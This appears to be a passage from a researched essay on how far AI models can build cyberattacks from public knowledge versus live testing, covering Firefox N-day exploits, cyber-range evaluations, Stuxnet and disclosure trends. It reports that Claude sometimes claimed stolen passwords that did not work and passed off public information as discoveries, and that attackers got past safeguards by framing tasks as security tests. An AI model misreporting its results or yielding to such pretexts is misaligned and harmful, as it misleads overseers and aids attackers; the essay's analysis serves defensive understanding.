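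An attack counted as successful if just opening a web page let the attacker read a file on the visitor's computer. That could expose saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest success took 12 hours. After setup, the computing for each version cost about $1,000.

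To get there, the model had to test and revise its attacks as well as read the fixes. In one attempt, it used a fix to gain control over some of the browser's memory, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file. It then worked out why its attempts were crashing, dropped approaches that failed and added further stages until the page worked as intended. Against the most recent versions, even this work on the published fixes wasn't enough, and the model also needed an unpublished flaw. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw by itself in every attempt.

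The model's memory of these particular flaws is very unlikely to explain the result, because the fixes came out after the model or shortly before it. The attacks also required nothing secret and no replies from a victim's machine. This is strong evidence that public knowledge and local testing together can produce a serious attack on a program used by about 200 million people.

The study doesn't measure how much testing contributed, because the model could run Firefox throughout and there was no comparison in which it could only read. The researchers also pointed the model towards unreleased fixes, so it didn't have to think of that strategy itself. The six successes were not independent, because the versions share most of their code and the attacks on the latest ones all depended on the same kind of help from an unpublished flaw. A single repair by Mozilla might therefore have prevented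 several of them.

The $1,000 also excludes the cost of getting started. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. An attacker's first exploit would probably cost between those two figures, depending on how much experimenting it took, and later ones would be much cheaper.

A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser also cost around $100,000 in computing and failed. Ament and colleagues warn that this failure is not strong evidence of safety, because better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They are right, but roughly the same spending produced six successes against Firefox and none against Chrome, so an attacker can't assume that money and a free copy of a program will be enough.

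No safeguard interfered with any of this, whether the researchers used the model through Z.ai or another provider. They had described the task as a security exercise, which a real attacker could do just as easily. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that keeps its own models' weights private, but Epoch AI's experience agrees with their finding.

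### How Mozilla has responded

Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make further similar attacks harder, but don't claim it rules them out.

Mozilla was already trying to shorten the patch gap. Firefox has had a faster release cycle since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*), and it now ships updates every week. This schedule wasn't fast enough to stop GLM 5.3. The six versions in the study covered 40 days, or just under a week each, so an attacker who built an exploit in two days would have more than four days to use it.

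Programmers usually publish a fix together with a test that checks whether the bug has come back, and such a test can show an attacker how the bug works. Mozilla has also gone back to keeping these tests private until the fix has shipped, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on a post by the Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley. It did so after seeing signs of its own that GLM 5.3 could exploit some of the bugs that stronger models had helped Mozilla fix.

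Another plan, from Mozilla, is to schedule fixes so that flaws in different layers of Firefox's defences aren't exposed at the same time, though it hasn't announced a date. An attacker normally needs one flaw to run code inside Firefox's sandbox and another to escape from it, so a published fix would give them only half of what they need. Epoch AI's results suggest that this would help but wouldn't be a complete answer, because GLM 5.3 supplied a missing piece itself when the published fixes didn't reveal everything it needed.

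Mozilla can't release every fix immediately, because defenders have to test their work too. According to Antipov, a new browser version needs several days of testing, since a faulty update could break the browser for millions of people. An attacker can try a broken exploit on their own machine as often as they like without anyone else noticing. Users also take time to install updates after release. Ament and colleagues advise keeping fixes private for as long as possible and not publishing several together if an attacker could combine them.

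### A weak barrier for software that anyone can copy

The need for testing counts against the claim that reading would be enough. Even a system with perfect recall can draw wrong conclusions from what it remembers. Better reasoning makes these errors less common, and a sufficiently capable system might get a short attack right the first time. But if each step has a 99% chance of working, a hundred-step attack would succeed only about 37% of the time.

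The need to test attacks does little to protect anyone who uses widely available software. An attacker can download the same program, run as many copies as they can afford, and fail thousands of times in private. By the time they attack a victim, they may need only one try. Testing can cost a few thousand dollars, which rules out some attackers, but zero-days have sold for far more.

The program doesn't have to be open source either. Anyone can buy a copy of Windows, for example, and practise on it. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a test on 21 security fixes for the Windows kernel. Mythos Preview turned 8 of them into complete exploits, each of which gave a user with few permissions full control of the machine. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

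### Where experiments are slow or expensive

Some flaws appear only when two events happen at almost the same moment. The same input may trigger such a flaw on one try and not on another, so a failed test is weak evidence that the guess being tested was wrong.

Suppose the timing works out once in 10,000 tries. If a try takes a tenth of a second, the attacker can expect to wait about 17 minutes for a success. If each failure freezes the machine and it needs a minute to restart, the expected wait is a week. Being reasonably sure that a suspected flaw *isn't* there takes even longer. About 30,000 failures in a row are needed before the chance of having missed it drops to 5%:

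$$0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$$

At a minute per try, one wrong guess wastes three weeks. An attacker can shorten the wait by running many copies at once. A thousand machines would cut the expected time from a week to ten minutes, though the total computing stays the same.

Agents can handle at least some flaws that depend on timing. Two of the dozen Firefox bugs that Mozilla chose to describe publicly were of this kind, and the test case for one of them worked reliably. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also exploited subtle timing flaws in Linux and other operating systems. These successes don't show how many other flaws the agents missed because the right timing never occurred.

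Attacks on physical equipment are harder to test, because an attacker can't copy the equipment a thousand times for the price of some computing time. Someone who wants to practise on an industrial controller has to buy one, run it at its normal speed and reset it after each failure. If resetting takes ten minutes, the 243 tries that one of García-Carrasco's agents made in two hours would take about 40 hours. A bad try might also destroy the device, and a motor that runs slightly too fast doesn't produce an error report like AddressSanitizer's. A software simulation avoids some of these problems, but it includes only the behaviour that its makers knew about and chose to model. For some equipment, an outsider can neither buy a copy nor find a good simulation.

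## Systems an outsider cannot copy or reach

An attacker can buy an industrial controller, though it may be awkward to practise on, but can't buy a copy of a particular hospital's network, with its passwords, unfinished repairs and forgotten old server. Breaking into that hospital takes both general skill, which works on any system of the same type, and target-specific knowledge. Public documents can teach much of the skill but seldom contain the facts about one hospital.

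| Fact about the target | Can an outsider learn it without contacting the target? |
|---|---|
| How a program it bought works | Usually, by reading the code or getting a copy |
| Which programs and versions it runs | Sometimes, from forum posts or stray documents |
| How software on its own servers works | Rarely |
| Its passwords | Only if they have leaked or are easy to guess |
| The layout of its internal network | Rarely |
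| How its security staff react to an intruder | Hardly ever |

An attacker can fill these gaps with live access, but often only after taking control of a machine inside the network. Unlike reading a manual, any activity on the network may also expose the attacker.

### Passwords

A random password is the clearest case of a fact that reading can't supply. A password of 12 letters and digits, chosen at random, is one of

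$$62^{12} \approx 3.2 \times 10^{21}$$

possibilities. At a thousand guesses a second, trying half of them would take about 50 billion years. Better reasoning doesn't help either, because nothing else in the world gives a clue to the answer.

Most people don't choose passwords at random. Suppose 1% of employees (an invented figure) use a password from a published list of common ones. The chance that none of a company's 1,000 employees does so is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. An attacker who needs one particular administrator's password is probably stuck, but one who can use anybody's account can make a lot of progress with general knowledge about people. This is largely why companies limit failed logins and ask for a second proof of identity.

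### Closed-source programs

Keeping source code secret is a weaker defence than keeping a password secret, because anyone who buys a program gets its compiled form. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs. They then gave the model both the reconstruction and the compiled program, and asked it to find vulnerabilities and check its conclusions against the compiled program where necessary, since the reconstruction might be wrong.

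The model did all this offline. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that could take down servers remotely and others that gave full control of a smartphone. The makers had not yet fixed any of these flaws in April 2026, so Carlini and colleagues couldn't describe them. Carlini and colleagues also gave no success rate. The test shows that a model can find flaws without the source code, but not how much the lack of it slows the model down.

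Software that runs only on its owner's servers is better protected, since an outsider has no copy to take apart. Agents can still attack it by watching how it responds, as Koyalwar's agents did with practice websites whose code they couldn't see. But without a private copy, they have to test every wrong guess on the real system. The owner can give an AI system the source code, the settings and a test copy to experiment on.

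### Naming the flaw for the agent

*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a single fact about a target helps an AI agent attack it, using 70 web targets that each had a known vulnerability. The agent first probed the target to identify the vulnerability. If it got this wrong, the researchers told it the answer. It then tried to exploit the vulnerability. The researchers ran each agent both with and without a library of tested examples, which is general knowledge that anyone could publish.

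Two agents, each tested with GPT-5 and with Gemini 3 Pro, attempted all 70 targets. Without the library, they identified 46% to 61% of the flaws by themselves. Once they had the right name for each flaw, from their own probing or from the researchers, they exploited 44% to 61%. With the library, they exploited 64% to 81%.

In a further test, five agents attacked 50 of the targets, making 250 attempts in each condition. Without the library, the agents exploited a flaw 142 times, but 51 of those successes came only after the researchers had named the flaw, leaving 91 without that help.

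| What the agents had | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Live access only | 91 of 250 (36%) |
| Live access and the name of the flaw | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| Live access, the name and the library | 188 of 250 (75%) |

The best agent reached 90% with the library, and the worst 62%.

The library also helped the agents learn about their targets. With it, they identified 87% of the flaws by themselves, up from 54%, although they were given no more information about the websites. An agent that knows what a flaw looks like from outside can recognise it among confusing responses. General knowledge therefore partly makes up for missing knowledge of a specific target, provided that the agent can probe that target.

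The gains would probably be smaller elsewhere. The library seems to have matched the targets closely, whereas several agents that Peng and colleagues tested did better without their less relevant stores. Each website was also sure to contain a published flaw, and nobody was defending the websites. The name of a flaw is also easier to supply than the layout of a factory.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, the best-known attack on industrial equipment, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The program came to light in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Max Smeets, a political scientist at ETH Zurich, describes the preparations in *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The attackers mapped the plant, rebuilt its equipment using centrifuges from Libya, and repeatedly tested their code on the copy. They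 needed nuclear scientists to make sure the copy was accurate. They also spread out the damage so that it looked accidental, and Iran fired some of its own scientists for incompetence.

Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, argued that cyberattacks would give a small extra advantage to countries that were already powerful. He thought that turning computer flaws into a weapon was complex, which made attacks harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally appreciated. His view was nearly the opposite of a common reading of Stuxnet, that hacking would let weak countries hurt strong ones cheaply.

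Lindsay and Lucas Kello, of Oxford University, debated this in *A Cyber Disagreement* after Kello had written of a "cyber revolution" and its dangers. One attack can't settle their dispute. According to a notice from the Hertie School, a university in Berlin where he spoke, Lindsay now sees Stuxnet as part of two decades of secret campaigns rather than a single event.

Parts of the work behind Stuxnet would be easier today, because a language model trained on a good deal of text about centrifuges and industrial controllers could do some of the engineering. But it couldn't get the Libyan centrifuges from public text, or the information that a Dutch agent gathered while posing as a mechanic.

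Stuxnet was also exceptionally demanding because it had to damage particular machines without anyone realising it was an attack. Someone who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. In December 2016, a Russian military group known as Sandworm cut off electricity in part of Ukraine using a publicly known flaw in Siemens equipment. Smeets says the group got better at such attacks as it learned how Ukraine's grid worked.

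The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, disrupted business systems, including billing, but never reached the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down as a precaution.

Some industrial systems are also easier to reach than their owners may realise. Mirko Zorz (2026), in *Thousands of wind and solar park systems sit exposed on the internet*, reports that the security company Modat and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre found 8,547 such systems at European wind and solar parks, and that the real number is higher. Someone who can connect to a system cannot necessarily control it, but they can learn things about that particular system that no manual provides.

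### People, money and organisation

Smeets makes a broader case in *No Shortcuts* (2022), a book about why governments struggle to build military hacking units, and summarises it in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022). More than 40 states have set up such units, but fewer than one might expect have carried out attacks. He lists five requirements: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. He considers people the most important, including linguists, analysts, strategists and lawyers as well as programmers.

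He argues that exploits matter less than outsiders suppose. He quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, who said that in large networks "persistence and focus will get you in" without zero-days. An attacker who understands a network better than its owner does can often succeed with publicly known flaws. Gaining that understanding takes time. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, broke into the Belgian telecoms company Belgacom in stages over 2010 and 2011. It also keeps a database of computers that belong to network engineers around the world, because they have access to so much else.

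Attackers must pay for servers, internet addresses and accounts that nobody can trace to them. A Russian group spent more than $95,000 on these when it targeted people involved in the 2016 US election. Attackers must also pay for somewhere to rehearse. Smeets cites the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter on the target, and how to handle it, than to find a flaw.

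Smeets's argument counts heavily against the idea that technical reading is enough. It is a weaker reason to expect that AI won't matter, because language models can also translate, analyse documents and write tools. Part of his list applies only to governments that obey the law, since neither a criminal nor an AI system acting without permission needs a lawyer to approve each target.

Smeets was undecided about how much AI would change the discovery of flaws, and worried more about what happens after a theft. Criminals used to steal gigabytes of files that they had no time to read, sometimes in a language they didn't know. Now they can use a model to find out quickly what they have. The same ability would help an intruder who has just copied a company's network diagrams and emails. A model's fast reading and good recall are most useful on private documents like these, but an attacker needs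 live access to get them.

### Simulated company networks

Until recently, models did poorly once a target had even simple defences. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) put known flaws behind web firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests. None of the seven models tested got past any of the three firewalls, with five tries at each. The models also did worse when they had to work out which of several machines had a flaw. These were not the strongest models of October 2025, so the result probably understated what was possible even then.

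The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on larger simulations. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported results for a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

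Mythos Preview failed on a second network, which included industrial equipment. It got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so this failure didn't show whether it could have handled the industrial equipment. The news item *Mythos AI Becomes First Model to Clear AISI Cyber Ranges, Surpassing GPT-5.5* reports that the model later completed both networks.

AISI stressed that neither network had anyone defending it, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It then built harder networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zeljka Zorz, 2026) describes the hardest, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. The network has separate sections for office work, administration and research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on individual machines. AISI didn't plant a route through it. The models began with a connection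 to the network and no passwords, and their goal was administrative control of the research section's Windows machines.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

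AISI gave the models an objective but no information about how to reach it, so the models had to work out the network's layout and weaknesses themselves. They "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. This is the strongest evidence so far that a model can acquire knowledge about a specific target without human help. But much of what the models learned came from the network they were attacking, so this isn't evidence that a model could learn the same things from documents alone.

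The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' safeguards were off. AISI had misconfigured a router, so the models could contact protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. A Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software had no fixes from September 2026 or later. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

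GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its attempts on Zero Energy, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate there is at least 74%. These attempts don't measure how often it would succeed on a different network.

### Defenders who respond

The most important thing missing from Zero Energy was a security team. Automatic protection blocks some of an intruder's actions, but nobody was there to notice a pattern, investigate it and cut the intruder off.

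An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack has twenty steps and each try at a step works half the time. With nobody watching, the attacker can keep trying until every step works. Now suppose that each failed try has a 10% chance of alerting someone who shuts the attacker out. If $p$ is the chance that a try works and $d$ the chance that a failure raises the alarm, the chance of completing one step in time is

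$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)d} = \frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

and the chance of completing all twenty is only about 15%.

A more skilled attacker is less likely to be caught. If 90% of tries work, the attacker finishes about 80% of the time against the same defenders. Someone who has practised on a private copy of the software will make fewer mistakes on the real network, so local testing can partly replace live access. The example overstates the attacker's chances by assuming that successful steps never raise the alarm, but it also understates them, because many real security teams take days to respond.

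Irregular tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its evaluation *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that models have improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

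That seems to contradict the result on Zero Energy, which AISI also describes as hardened. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", and AISI's router error may have affected the result. Scores on separate evasion exercises also can't show how long a model would last against a security team looking for it. AISI says it plans to test models against defenders who respond, and until someone does, the best evidence comes from real attacks.

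### An espionage campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a hacking group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on other organisations. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into some of them.

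Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who relied mostly on free, publicly available security tools instead of writing their own. Their main contribution was software that let Claude operate those tools for long periods. The campaign therefore supports the claim that public techniques can be enough for serious attacks. But people chose the victims, and Claude had live access to the victims' systems, which it used to map them and find out which stolen passwords worked.

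Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these false reports an obstacle to fully automatic attacks because people had to check the results. An attacker looking for memory errors can test a program on their own computer, where a crash confirms the error immediately. But the only sure way to check a stolen password is to use it, and the victim may notice.

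Most of this account relies on Anthropic's own statements. The company saw the campaign only because the attackers used its servers, and it could stop them by closing their accounts. It would not have had this view of attackers running an open-weight model on their own machines. Since the campaign, models have improved a great deal, and Lbath and colleagues note that agents under test have broken into outside organisations' systems.

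### More disclosures, but no faster attacks

If AI systems had made attackers much more effective, we might expect to see some trace of it in public records. Lbath and colleagues, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and universities in Grenoble and Maryland, looked for one in a decade of data. They found large changes in the number of flaws people report.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
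|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities published, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
| Records that name an AI system as the finder | 268 (whole year) | 2,290 (January to October) |
| Share rated critical or high | 46% (whole year) | 56% (July to October) |

Few records mention any tool, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. But finders with no previous credits received 70% of the credits in 2026, after their share had fallen for years, which is consistent with AI having contributed.

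Software makers' reports on their own products rose 2.8 times, compared with 1.6 times for reports from bodies such as research groups and bounty programmes. Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most so far from AI systems that look for flaws. This may be partly because owners have private code and test systems that outsiders lack.

Attacks, by contrast, did not come noticeably sooner. The researchers measured the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Among flaws that reached the catalogue within 90 days, the median was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, between 24% and 30% of the entries had entered the catalogue by the day the flaw was published, and this share showed no trend.

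Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't yet tell from the records which is right. Defenders may have dealt with more flaws, and worse ones, as quickly as before. Alternatively, attackers may not yet be using AI systems at scale, or may be using them in ways the catalogues don't record.

The second explanation looks more likely for the period studied. The attack figures cover only flaws published up to mid-July 2026, when Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview to selected partners. Z.ai didn't release GLM 5.3 until August. Most attackers therefore couldn't yet have used the models that did best in the browser tests. Defenders also probably didn't keep up everywhere, since organisations had fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025.

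A median of a few days also leaves little room for improvement. Lbath and colleagues cite Mandiant's figures for the average time between a fix and the first known attack, which fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software in 2023, so the attackers who act first were already fast without AI. Mandiant's estimate for 2025 was minus 7 days, which means that attacks typically began a week before the fix.

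Difficulty writing exploits may never have held most attackers back, just as difficulty writing emails probably didn't limit phishing. If attackers instead lack time to investigate each victim, as Smeets's argument would suggest, AI agents might let them attack more organisations without attacking any of them sooner. CISA's catalogue wouldn't show this change, because it lists each flaw once, however many organisations attackers have used it against.
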